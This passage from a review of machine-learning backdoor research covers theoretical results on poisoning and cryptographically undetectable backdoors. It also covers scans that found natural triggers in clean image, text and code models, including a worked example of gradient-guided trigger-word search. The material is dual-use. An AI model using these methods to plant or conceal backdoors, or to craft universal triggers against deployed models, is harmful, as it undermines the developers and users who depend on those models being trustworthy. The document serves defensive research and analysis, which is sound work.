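Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found a related symmetry in a different game. The trigger is a single input, and the defender receives a function and an input and must judge whether that input activates a backdoor. Suppose that every permitted function returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knows the trigger in advance can start with the function that returns 1 on the trigger and move the 1 to a random other input. The new function gives a different output on the trigger, as a backdoor should. The attacker has in effect removed an existing backdoor, so what the defender receives looks like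 any honest function paired with a random input.

Christiano and colleagues break the symmetry by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. A defender with unlimited computing power can then succeed almost every time, provided that the backdoored function differs from the original on a small enough share of inputs. The size of that share depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the permitted functions are. Detection is therefore possible because of an assumption about how the attacker gets the trigger, which nobody can check by examining the model.

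### Spare capacity and poisoning

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when poisoning can plant a backdoor. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. They assume the learner chooses a model that fits the training set as well as possible. A successful attack then exists exactly when the capacity for inputs carrying a permitted trigger is at least one. A capacity of k allows k attacks at once, each with its own trigger.

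A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Suppose the bottom right pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every clean picture. The clean data then do not constrain its weight. An attacker can set the weight by adding pictures in which the pixel is bright and the label is false, much as Gu and colleagues did with handwritten digits. The number of poisoned pictures needed does not grow with the number of clean ones, so they can be a tiny fraction of a large dataset. More generally, if each input has d numbers but the clean data vary in only s independent directions, the spare capacity is at least d − s. But if the data fill the whole region of possible inputs, a linear classifier has no spare capacity and the attack is impossible.

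Capacity depends on the type of model and the data, so a high value shows that an attack was possible, not that one took place. High capacity may also allow natural triggers, because clean data do not determine how a model should treat inputs unlike any in training. Manoj and Blum do not analyse these natural triggers, though they remark that a backdoor attack can be seen as exploiting spurious features. The antlers arise as a trigger for a different reason, which is that they are a real feature of the target class.

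Manoj and Blum also prove that detection is possible if the learner knows which changes the attacker may make to an input and can train a model to withstand all of them. With enough data, training then either produces a model that resists the backdoor or fails in a way that shows that the data is corrupted, because the poisoned examples contradict the clean ones. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the loss under this kind of training rose with the share of poisoned examples. The method relies on false labels, so it would probably not detect the pasted hats, which appeared on correctly labelled cats.

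### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider an attacker who trains the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by altering the application very slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove that a backdoor can be undetectable in two settings, which differ in how much the bank can see.

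In the black-box setting, the bank can only submit inputs and observe answers. The company takes an ordinary classifier and adds a check for digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and changes its answer when the signature is valid. This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even by examining the classifier's code. However, someone who reads the code may notice the signature check. The change to an input that activates the backdoor depends on the message, so there is no single pattern for trigger inversion to reconstruct.

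In the white-box setting, the bank sees everything, including the weights and training data. The proofs for this setting cover two kinds of network with one hidden layer whose weights are random. The company follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. In networks that use cosine functions, the backdoors are undetectable if lattice problems are hard to solve. These problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers also relies on their difficulty. In networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, the backdoors are undetectable if it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a large random graph. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors would survive if the company or the bank trained the random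 weights further, as developers usually do.

Goldwasser and colleagues stress that these backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples. An attacker can add one even if the honest training procedure would produce a model with no adversarial examples, and even if the bank verifies every step of training except the source of the random numbers. Using the backdoor requires the secret key, while anybody may be able to exploit a natural weakness. The backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, they put the change needed for a natural adversarial example at about √d, and for the backdoor at about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, these are 100 and 2.5.

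Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) weaken two of these contrasts in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether outsiders could find equally good adversarial examples without the key. For the lattice-based backdoor, outsiders can efficiently find better ones, so the key gives its owner a convenient attack but not an exclusive one.

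These results concern backdoors that a tester cannot detect, whereas the company in the traffic-sign example has already found a trigger. With the lattice-based backdoor, finding the key would reveal the trigger's origin. The tampered weights have a regular pattern along the direction given by the key, and untampered random weights should almost never have this pattern. No efficient algorithm can find the direction, but anyone who obtained the key could check for the pattern.

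Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction removes even this evidence. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers cannot stretch or shrink differences too much. The tampered and honest models have almost the same distribution, so even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The backdoor is a fixed change that turns any input into a distant one with almost the same output, but it does not force a particular wrong answer.

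Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, so the existence of a pair is no evidence of tampering. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find these pairs efficiently. Producing one is therefore strong evidence of having planted it, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to prove that they trained a model.

### What the results cover

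The cryptographic results do not apply directly to data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspected that poisoning would not give undetectable backdoors, because existing statistical tests can detect traces of it. Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

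Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a harder rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

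The defender still needs examples of triggers, which the model's weights do not directly supply. Kaneko tried generating them by trigger inversion for rules that required several secret strings to appear together. Inversion worked as well as true labels when the rule had one or two strings, but most runs failed when it had ten. Recovering a rule also does not show whether anyone planted it. Models learn shortcuts from labelled examples in ordinary training too, so a defender could recover "a soccer field means a schoolyard" in the same way.

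*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies how hard it is to determine whether a network has any working trigger. It proves that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks and triggers built from a fixed set of values. This class contains questions of the form "is there a trigger such that, for every input, some condition holds?", and computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than certifying that a network resists small changes to a given input. The result concerns the worst case, so many actual networks may be easy to check. The problem is only to determine whether a trigger exists, so the answer would be yes for a natural trigger as well as a planted one.

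These results rule out a test that works for all data and all attacks. They do not imply that every planted trigger resembles a natural one, and much narrower tests can succeed. Suppose an inspector has the training data and knows what both clean and poisoned examples look like, and no clean example could be mistaken for a poisoned one. If the attacker poisons each example with a probability of 1%, the inspector can go wrong only if a tampered dataset contains no poisoned examples. In Pichler and colleagues' setup, the chance of this is 0.99^N / 2 for N examples, or about 0.3% for 500.

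The yellow Post-it notes in Gu and colleagues' experiment come close to this case. Honest photographers seldom take many pictures of stop signs with the same sticker and label them all as speed-limit signs, so anyone who found such pictures in the training data would have good reason to suspect an attack. Someone who traced the antler trigger to the training data would find ordinary photographs of deer. Without the training data, an inspector has to rely on whatever differences the two kinds of trigger leave in the model itself.

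## Scans of clean-trained image, text and code models

In theory, clean-trained models can have triggers, but the theory doesn't predict how common they are. Tao and colleagues ran trigger inversion on public image and text models, and Chen and colleagues ran it on code models. None of these models was known to have been attacked. Both groups report that natural triggers are widespread, but the triggers work on anywhere from a few per cent of inputs to nearly all of them.

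### The image models and the kinds of trigger

Tao and colleagues drew 20 ImageNet models at random from the 36 on the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and 20 CIFAR-10 models from the 32 in two popular public collections. They added 14 text models. The 2022 version of the study also included two models that analyse compiled programs, for a total of 56, while the 2024 version left those two out, for a total of 54. The researchers assumed the models were clean because they trusted the places that published them, and it is hard to believe that attackers had planted triggers in every one.

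Both versions report 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Tao and colleagues probably counted only the image models, because they describe the 315 as covering all four of their classes of image trigger. The total also stayed the same when they dropped the two program-analysis models, but it should have fallen if it had included them. If so, the average is about eight backdoors for each of the 40 image models.

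To decide what to look for, they took 11 published attacks on image models and searched the clean models for triggers of the same form. They sorted the attacks into four classes, according to what the attacker has to keep small:

- Class I limits the number of altered pixels. It includes the ordinary patch and the "dynamic" trigger, whose pattern and position vary from picture to picture according to a fixed rule. In the "input-aware" attack, a second network also chooses the trigger's shape. The composite attack joins half of one picture to half of another.
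- Class II limits the total change over all pixels. It includes WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and an "invisible" attack that hides a short code in the picture as faint noise.
- Class III limits the largest change to any single pixel. Its attacks overlay a faint second picture (blend), imitate a reflection in glass, or add stripes (SIG).
- Class IV limits the change in the picture's style, as a separate network measures it. It includes photo filters and DFST, which gives pictures the colours of a sunrise.

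### A search with a limit on size

For each kind of trigger, Tao and colleagues minimised a loss with two parts. In simplified notation it is

L(f(g(x)), y_t) + λk(d/β)^b

where g is the trigger function, d is the size of the change it makes, and β is the largest size allowed. The first part works as in Neural Cleanse. The second part depends on the exponent b, which is greater than 1. Suppose that b is 10 and k is 1. A trigger at half the limit then adds about 0.001 before weighting by λ, a trigger at the limit adds 1, and a trigger at twice the limit adds 1,024. The optimiser can therefore use almost any size below β at little cost but can hardly go above it.

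Neural Cleanse, by contrast, keeps shrinking the mask because it compares mask sizes between classes. Tao and colleagues only needed to know whether a working trigger fit within a size limit, so they accepted a natural trigger if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

The search also needs an adjustable formula for g. For local changes, the researchers used a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, but let both depend on the picture so that the trigger can move and change shape. For changes to the whole picture, they used an encoder to turn the picture into a list of features, a small adjustable layer to alter them, and a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. When they first tried the method on backdoored models, most of the triggers it returned resembled the planted ones, and some that looked different still worked on every picture.

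On the clean models, the researchers tried five or six random target classes for universal triggers and three to five random pairs of classes for label-specific ones. Most searches used only 300 ImageNet pictures or 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, though those for dynamic and input-aware triggers needed thousands. The researchers then measured the ASR on the whole test set, or on all test pictures of the victim class. A trigger that worked only on the pictures used in the search would have had a low ASR.

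### What the scans found in image models

Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made a clean-trained VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to a single class. The patch covers less than 1% of the picture. The planted patch in a poisoned ImageNet model they show for comparison covers 4.6%, about five times as much. In another clean model, a dynamic trigger covering 6% of the picture caused every cat to be classified as a bird.

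The VGG16 patch is slightly smaller than the junco-beak patch that Liu and colleagues found in their clean ImageNet model. The beak patch made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, but both are small birds. The VGG16 patch is more surprising because it works on images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its success can't depend on the original class resembling the target.

On CIFAR-10, the success rate depends a lot on the kind of trigger. The figures are averages over the 20 models that Tao and colleagues scanned.

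| Kind of trigger | Class | ASR, universal (%) | ASR, label-specific (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | I | 88.31 | 94.52 |
| Dynamic | I | 83.58 | 89.22 |
| Input-aware | I | 57.73 | 46.99 |
| Composite | I | 99.95 | 99.96 |
| Warping (WaNet) | II | 31.50 | 44.50 |
| Invisible | II | 95.53 | 91.22 |
| Blend | III | 86.39 | 94.67 |
| Reflection | III | 79.72 | 83.92 |
| Stripes (SIG) | III | 68.65 | 73.45 |
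| Filter | IV | 67.99 | 68.31 |
| Sunrise style (DFST) | IV | 89.78 | 96.64 |

Every model had a universal patch with an ASR above 75%. Warping was the exception among the 11 kinds, with a universal ASR of 19% to 46%. That is above the 10% expected from guessing but much too low for a dependable attack. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers of this kind do not occur, and suggest this is because real photographs do not contain such twisted lines. This failure is useful evidence that the search does not find every kind of trigger researchers look for.

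Each universal figure is the average of the models' best results among the targets tried, so a class picked at random would probably score lower. The best result is still a sensible measure of the danger, since an attacker can choose the easiest target. It is also relevant to detectors, which typically scan every class and raise an alarm if any one looks suspicious. Tao and colleagues found that label-specific patches were generally less successful than universal ones across the classes they tried, which the averages in the table do not show. Some models apparently separate certain pairs of classes by features that a small patch cannot imitate.

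The 11 published attacks do not cover every type of trigger either. Tao and colleagues tried another type, which changes a picture's frequencies. A picture can be written as a sum of waves, where broad waves carry the overall shading and fine ones the sharp detail, and the trigger replaces part of this sum. With a tight limit on the change, they found such triggers in all 20 CIFAR-10 models, and the triggers sent an average of 89.4% of pictures to one class. The altered pictures seem to have raindrops or ripples on them. A different list of trigger types would therefore have given a different total from 315.

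The researchers also ran three existing scanners on the same models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53, and DualTanh found 65, all with patch triggers. DualTanh is the mask-free method of Tao, Shen and colleagues, which the 2024 version calls Pixel. Comparing these counts with the new method's 315 overstates its advantage, because it searched for 11 kinds of trigger and the older tools were built mainly for patches.

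The smaller numbers are more worrying for someone inspecting a model of unknown history, because they come from Neural Cleanse, ABS and DualTanh, which are tools for finding planted triggers. In these scans, the tools returned dozens of working triggers that nobody had planted.

### Half-pictures and adversarial patterns

The composite trigger has the highest ASR in the table, but it is much less interesting than some of the others because it replaces half of the picture. Tao and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since half a picture from another class will very likely change the model's answer. A person might also name the other class, as in Liu and colleagues' example of a picture that covers 80% of an image, so the trigger fails the condition on human perception. It passes only because a size limit stands in for that condition, and the limit for composite triggers is 50% of the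 picture.

In Tao and colleagues' example of a planted composite trigger, a poisoned model labels a picture of a car "cat" when the picture also contains an aeroplane. No ordinary feature of cats explains that answer, so planted and natural composite triggers have little in common apart from their size. The count would be better without the composite triggers. If each of the 40 image models contributed one, removing them would leave about 275 of the 315 and hardly change the overall finding.

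A more general objection, close to Wang and Zhao's, is that the remaining triggers are just adversarial perturbations. The search can adjust 1,452 colour values in a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, so many that it may simply have found a patch-shaped universal adversarial perturbation.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives some support to this objection. It reports that patterns used as planted triggers had an ASR near chance on clean models trained on three image datasets, at about 10% for CIFAR-10, 1% for a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 0.5% for one with 200. The paper concludes that clean models have no inherent backdoor region. That conclusion is too strong, because these patterns were chosen without regard to the clean model, whereas Tao and colleagues searched for patterns that suit it. The two results are compatible, since a carefully computed pattern may work very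 well on a clean model even if an arbitrary one does nothing.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that when a search returns a pattern other than the planted trigger, nobody can tell whether that pattern uses the planted weakness without also controlling how it acts on the model's internal features. A high attack success rate (ASR) alone therefore does not show why a pattern works.

Tao and colleagues reply with two pieces of evidence, besides pointing to the narrower scope of universal perturbations. One comes from a published method that can guarantee a model's answer against universal perturbations of limited size. The method gave guarantees for 66% of handwritten digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but for none of either once the researchers added natural patch triggers.

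The other evidence comes from adversarial training, a common defence in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels. This should remove natural triggers if they are just ordinary adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues scanned five ImageNet models that other researchers had adversarially trained, each with a different limit on the adversarial change. With the lower limits, natural patches still had an ASR above 70%. With a limit of 5, the patch had to be larger than the planted one used for comparison, so it no longer counted as a natural trigger. But that model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 56%, compared with 76% after normal training. Results for style triggers were less predictable, with an ASR of 20% in a model trained with a limit of 1 and 60% in one trained with a limit of 3.

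These results show that defences against small changes do not protect against patches. The defences may fail simply because a patch is a bigger change than any the model saw in training, so the results do not show that patches exploit a different weakness. Adversarial training of this kind limits the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values, and the largest limit was 5. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels that changes each colour value by half of its full range measures about 19.

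The reply establishes a difference in form, but it doesn't answer the objection about causes. A detector, however, would report a small, reliable patch whatever the cause. The objection is a reason to doubt that "backdoor" is the right word, but the counts still show how easily a search can find working triggers in clean models.

### Searching for trigger words

Researchers had found triggers in clean text models some years earlier. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looked for short strings of words that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to the beginning or end of any input.

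An optimiser can make a pixel slightly redder, but there is nothing halfway between "the" and "film". Text models do, however, convert each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss changes smoothly with these numbers. The search starts with a trigger such as "the the the" and puts it in front of a batch of, say, positive film reviews. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss for the answer "negative" would change as each number in the trigger's embeddings changed. For every word in the vocabulary, it estimates the effect of a swap as

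(e′ − e) · ∇L

where e is the embedding of the present word, e′ is that of the candidate, and ∇L is the gradient. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, "the" were at (1, 0), and the gradient were (0.5, −2). A candidate at (0, 1) differs from "the" by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in the loss is −0.5 − 2, or −2.5. A candidate at (2, 0) gives an estimate of +0.5. The search would pick the first candidate because its estimated loss is lower.

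The estimate is rough because it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from one word to another. The search therefore keeps several of the best candidates for each position, measures the actual loss with each, and carries the best combinations forward to the next position. It repeats this on new batches until the trigger stops improving.

On a sentiment classifier, the search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word could reduce it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words with an obvious sentiment from the search, which could otherwise have returned a word like "amazing" to make a negative review look positive.

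Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model answered "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first. Some readers might also take the added word as a denial, although "nobody a man is playing music" is ungrammatical. The attack had less effect on pairs that really were contradictions, where the five most harmful words lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues trace this to biases in the training data.

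A third experiment tested models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The researchers added text containing a wrong answer of their choice. For questions beginning with "who", the added text made one model answer "donald trump" 48.3% of the time. As a control, they added the name without the surrounding trigger words, which worked much less often, so the model was responding to more than the presence of another name.

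*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a major drawback of the method: longer triggers come out as nonsense that a human reader would notice, because the method updates each word separately. Later methods generate the words together to make triggers more natural. Natural wording helps an attacker avoid notice, but a detector's search doesn't need readable triggers and may well return nonsense from both clean and poisoned models.

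### Natural triggers in text classifiers

Tao and colleagues searched for similar triggers in 14 public text classifiers. Ten classify film reviews as positive or negative, and four sort news articles into four topics. The researchers used two text inversion tools, PICCOLO and DBS. Because words are discrete, these tools represent each trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then adjust the weights until one word has nearly all the weight.

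All 14 models had triggers of at most ten words with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. The researchers searched for these triggers using at most 40 reviews or 80 news articles, then tested them on the full test sets. A single word had an ASR of 84.78% on one review classifier, and four-word triggers exceeded 94% on three others. On the news classifiers, triggers of two to six words exceeded 90%.

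Tao and colleagues' best-known example is the word "tomatoes". Adding it to film reviews made a clean model misclassify 90% of the test reviews in two collections, one with 25,000 reviews and the other with 1,066. In the example they print, a writer calls a film beautiful and gorgeous, but the model judges the review negative once "tomatoes" appears near the end. The word has no bearing on the film's quality, though it is part of the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A reader would take it for a slip and ignore it, so it meets the condition on human perception better than many of the image triggers do.

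Their trigger for the opposite direction, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes a negative review count as positive. This is close to the kind of result that Wallace and colleagues excluded in advance. The words are praise, so a sentiment model should give them some weight, but this one gives them too much, letting them outweigh a full sentence of complaint about a clumsy film. A count of text triggers that includes relevant words like these will overstate how often clean models respond to irrelevant ones.

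The text results also show little difference between what the two names, "universal adversarial perturbation" and "natural backdoor", describe. Wallace and colleagues introduced their triggers as a new form of universal adversarial perturbation, and those triggers are targeted. Tao and colleagues cite the same search as a way to construct natural backdoors that swap words for synonyms. Their argument that universal perturbations are untargeted and cover the whole input therefore applies to the original image version but not to text.

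### Triggers in code models

Chen and colleagues looked for triggers in models that read program code. The trigger is a new name for a variable or function. Renaming a variable consistently does not change what the program does, so in principle it should not change a model's answer. This makes the test clearer for code than for pictures or film reviews, where someone has to judge whether a change has altered the meaning.

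The study covered four tasks. In defect detection, a model decides whether C or C++ code contains a flaw, and the trigger must reverse its answer. In code search, the model ranks Python code by how well it matches a query, and the trigger must raise a piece of code's rank for queries containing "file" or "data". In summarisation, the model describes a Python function in words, and the trigger must change "open" to "close" or "read" to "write", or the reverse. In repair, the model corrects faulty Java code, and the trigger must swap "true" with "false" or "equal" with "not equal".

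This makes 12 settings, two each for defect detection and search and four each for summarisation and repair. The researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder and tested them in all 12, giving 36 scenarios. They also tested two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, in the four summarisation settings without further training, which brought the total to 44. They tested a sixth model, GPT-3.5, separately.

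Chen and colleagues found the triggers with EliBadCode, an inversion tool for code models. It discards words that would break the programming language's rules for names, then uses gradients to swap the remaining words in and out, much as Wallace and colleagues did. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only inputs for which the model did not already give the target answer. The table shows averages over the settings in each task.

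| Task and measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, ASR (%) | 37.7 | 6.4 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Summarisation, ASR (%) | 5.8 | 13.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Repair, ASR (%) | 5.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | – | – |
| Search, average rank (% of list) | 27.2 | 28.1 | 26.5 | – | – |

The code search experiments measure rank instead of ASR, so a lower number means a more effective trigger. After the researchers retrained the models to ignore the triggers, the average rank was 48.7%, which is roughly where the code would be without a working trigger. The triggers have a real effect, moving code from the middle of the list to the top 30%, but few programmers read that far down.

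Only UniXcoder's defect detector comes close to the ASRs of the image and text classifiers, with 62% in one direction and 74% in the other. But it classifies only 65.6% of ordinary code correctly, on a task with two possible answers, and CodeBERT only 61.3%. Tao and colleagues' proposed definition requires a model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, and these models barely qualify. When a model is often unsure, its answers also tend to be easy to change. Low accuracy cannot fully explain the ASRs, though, because CodeT5 is the least accurate of the three, at 60.4%, and has by far the lowest ASR.

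In summarisation and repair, the model has to write a particular wrong word, and most triggers caused this on fewer than one input in ten. The highest figure was 22.4%, for making CodeT5 write "close" in place of "open". Chen and colleagues compared the natural triggers with planted ones in defect detection and code search. In defect detection, the planted triggers had ASRs near 100% on all three models. Most of the 44 scenarios produced a weak trigger at best by the usual standard, which is that a trigger works reliably on many inputs. Chen and colleagues call natural backdoors prevalent in these models, which is true only if success on a few per cent of inputs is enough to count as a backdoor.

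The larger models were no more resistant. StarCoder averaged 5.4% and DeepSeek-Coder 7.1%, about the same as the smaller models on the same task. But the versions tested had only 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger coding models in use in 2026.

GPT-3.5 was harder to scan because outsiders do not have its weights. Chen and colleagues first had it write summaries of Java functions, then trained a model of 350 million parameters to imitate them. They searched this copy for triggers and tried the results on GPT-3.5. The trigger that changed "open" to "close" worked on 12% of inputs. Two others worked on the copy but not on GPT-3.5, and the search found no working trigger for the fourth setting. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the result does show that someone can find a weak trigger without access to the model's weights.

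### Whether the code triggers are learned shortcuts

Chen and colleagues answer the adversarial objection differently from Tao and colleagues. They argue that the search only reveals shortcuts the model had already learned, though some of their examples support this more strongly than others.

The most convincing example is from code search. Given the query "Read credentials from file", CodeBERT ranked a code snippet containing a hard-coded secret key sixth. Changing the variable name "path" to "filename" moved the snippet up to second. The name "filename" appears in 3.66% of the Python samples in the dataset, so the model had many chances to associate it with files. A programmer could also choose that name and unintentionally move insecure code up the results. But "filename" is a reasonable clue that code deals with files, so the model's use of it is only partly a mistake.

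In a second example, StarCoder correctly described a function as closing an item. After the researchers renamed the variable "id" to "jupyter_eid", the model described the function as opening a project. The two parts of this name appear in 0.03% and 0.05% of the Python samples. A programmer is unlikely to use the combination by accident, and nothing in the name suggests opening anything.

The third example supports the argument least. CodeBERT stopped reporting a defect when the researchers renamed a variable "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". Chen and colleagues searched the defect-detection dataset for the parts of this name and found "TYPE" in about 10% of samples, "word" in 1%, "Token" in only two samples and "Choice" in none. They note that all five words occur together in tens of thousands of files on GitHub, but appearing in the same file is very different from forming one variable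 name. The model cannot have learned from the defect dataset that "Choice" goes with defect-free code. It may have learned something relevant in its earlier training on other code, or the full name may be an adversarial string.

Each trigger found in a clean-trained model therefore has to be checked individually. The trigger "filename" probably reflects something the model learned from its data, but a trigger made of five unrelated words may reflect only a gap in what it learned. Neither the attack success rate (ASR) nor the fact that the model was clean-trained is enough to distinguish these cases. That requires experiments that change the training data or remove parts of the trigger and measure how the trigger's effect changes.

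## Experiments on what causes natural triggers

In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues studied triggers in clean-trained models that analyse compiled programs, and attributed them to defects in the datasets, the training processes or both. Other researchers have tried to identify the cause more precisely. Tests on a finished model can show which feature of the input misleads it, but showing why the model became sensitive to that feature requires comparing models trained differently.

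Researchers usually compare models with a transfer test, in which they find a trigger on one model and try it on others that share its data, its architecture (the layout of layers and connections) or its training settings. If the trigger still works on models that share little except the data, it probably comes from the data.

### Triggers that work on other models

Tao and colleagues took eight public CIFAR-10 models from one collection. Using 100 pictures, they searched for triggers that worked on a VGG13, a ResNet18 and a GoogLeNet at once, then tried the resulting four triggers on the other five models. A patch and a style change each made the models classify any picture as a cat, and another patch and style change each made them classify only dogs as cats.

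Most of the triggers had ASRs above 70% on models that were not used in the search. The weakest, the universal style change, still worked on about half of the test pictures on three of the models, where guessing would give 10%. A quirk in one model's weights should not carry over to models with different architectures and weights. Tao and colleagues therefore conclude that the dataset is an important cause, and they suspect that the models all learn similar low-level spurious features from it.

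This interpretation is reasonable, but the test has two weaknesses. First, the search kept only triggers that worked on all three architectures and discarded any that were specific to one model. The result therefore shows that some triggers transfer between models, but it doesn't establish that a typical trigger would. Second, the experiment never varied the dataset. A stronger test would train similar models on different photographs of the same ten classes and check whether the triggers stopped working.

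In a later experiment, the same researchers addressed the first weakness by training three models, each on a random 80% of the training pictures, and searching each model separately using the same pair of classes. All the triggers were mostly blue pixels. They had ASRs of 92% to 95% on the models they came from and 81% to 96% on the other two. So a trigger can transfer even if the search uses only one model. But any two of the random samples share about four-fifths of their pictures, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with different data.

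### Architecture

Tao and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by building triggers on two models from one family and trying them on models inside and outside it. Triggers from two ResNets worked reasonably well on a third ResNet and less well on two small VGG models, although the patches still worked on some larger models from other families. Triggers from two VGG models worked on other VGG models but much less well on other families, except for the patch that turned dogs into cats. Results for the DenseNet family were similar.

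The exception may be related to the classes. Cats and dogs look alike, so a few cat features may be enough to change the answer in almost any model. Tao and colleagues think this patch comes from the dataset. As further evidence that the data matter more than the architecture, they note that triggers built using a diverse set of architectures work on all of them. This argument is weaker, because a search over diverse models will select for triggers that work across them.

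The researchers later made their most informative comparison by training a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer treats a picture as a sequence of small tiles, and differs from a ResNet much more than a VGG does. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but a patch that made the transformer classify 80% of dogs as cats also made the ResNet-50 do the same for 72% of dogs. The transformer's patch showed features of cats, while the ResNet-50's patch looked like random pixels.

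Both models learned from the same dataset, so the data alone cannot explain a trigger that works on only one of them. The patch with cat features presumably transfers because both models learned what cats look like. The random-looking patch seems to exploit something specific to the ResNet, which makes it more like an adversarial perturbation than a learned shortcut. If so, "natural trigger" covers patterns with different causes, and counting triggers in clean models does not show how many come from the data.

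### Training settings

Tao and colleagues also retrained a ResNet18 from scratch several times, changing one setting each time. They varied the batch size (the number of pictures per weight update), the number of passes through the data, the learning rate, the learning rate schedule, the weight decay and the optimiser. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original. They then tried the triggers from their first transfer test on the retrained models.

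Reducing the batch size from 256 to 128 or 64 lowered the attack success rates by around 20%, though they stayed at about 50% or more. A different optimiser weakened the universal patch, and different schedules affected the universal style change. The other settings made little difference. These figures probably understate how vulnerable the retrained models were, because the researchers tested them with triggers found on the first model. A new search might have found triggers that worked as well on the retrained models as the old ones had on the first.

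None of these settings involved adversarial training, which correlated with false positives in the TrojAI programme. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model against patch triggers that they generated during training. The ASR for patches fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 93% to 91%. The model could evidently recognise the pictures without most of what the patches exploited. So even if the data supply the features behind a trigger, the training procedure can strongly affect how much the model relies on them.

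The retraining did not help against every kind of trigger. The composite trigger, which replaces half of the picture, still worked every time, and the ASR for a sunrise style only fell from 90% to 73%. Training against style triggers instead reduced the sunrise ASR to 36% but left the ASR for patches at 82%. This suggests that patches and style changes depend largely on different features, so natural triggers may not have a single cause.

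### An explanation based on geometry

In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues propose a cause inside the network. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, x, y and z, and a trigger sets z to 5. Every input with the trigger then lies in the plane z = 5. If the model answers "dog" everywhere in that plane, the trigger works on every input. Pictures have thousands of pixel values, so the plane becomes a hyperplane, its equivalent in more dimensions.

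Wang and colleagues argue that even a complicated network can give the same answer across a whole hyperplane because its activation functions consist of straight pieces. ReLU, for example, is flat for negative values and a straight slope for positive ones. If a neuron's values are always positive, ReLU passes them on unchanged, and that part of the network becomes linear. Whether this happens depends partly on chance, since training begins with random weights.

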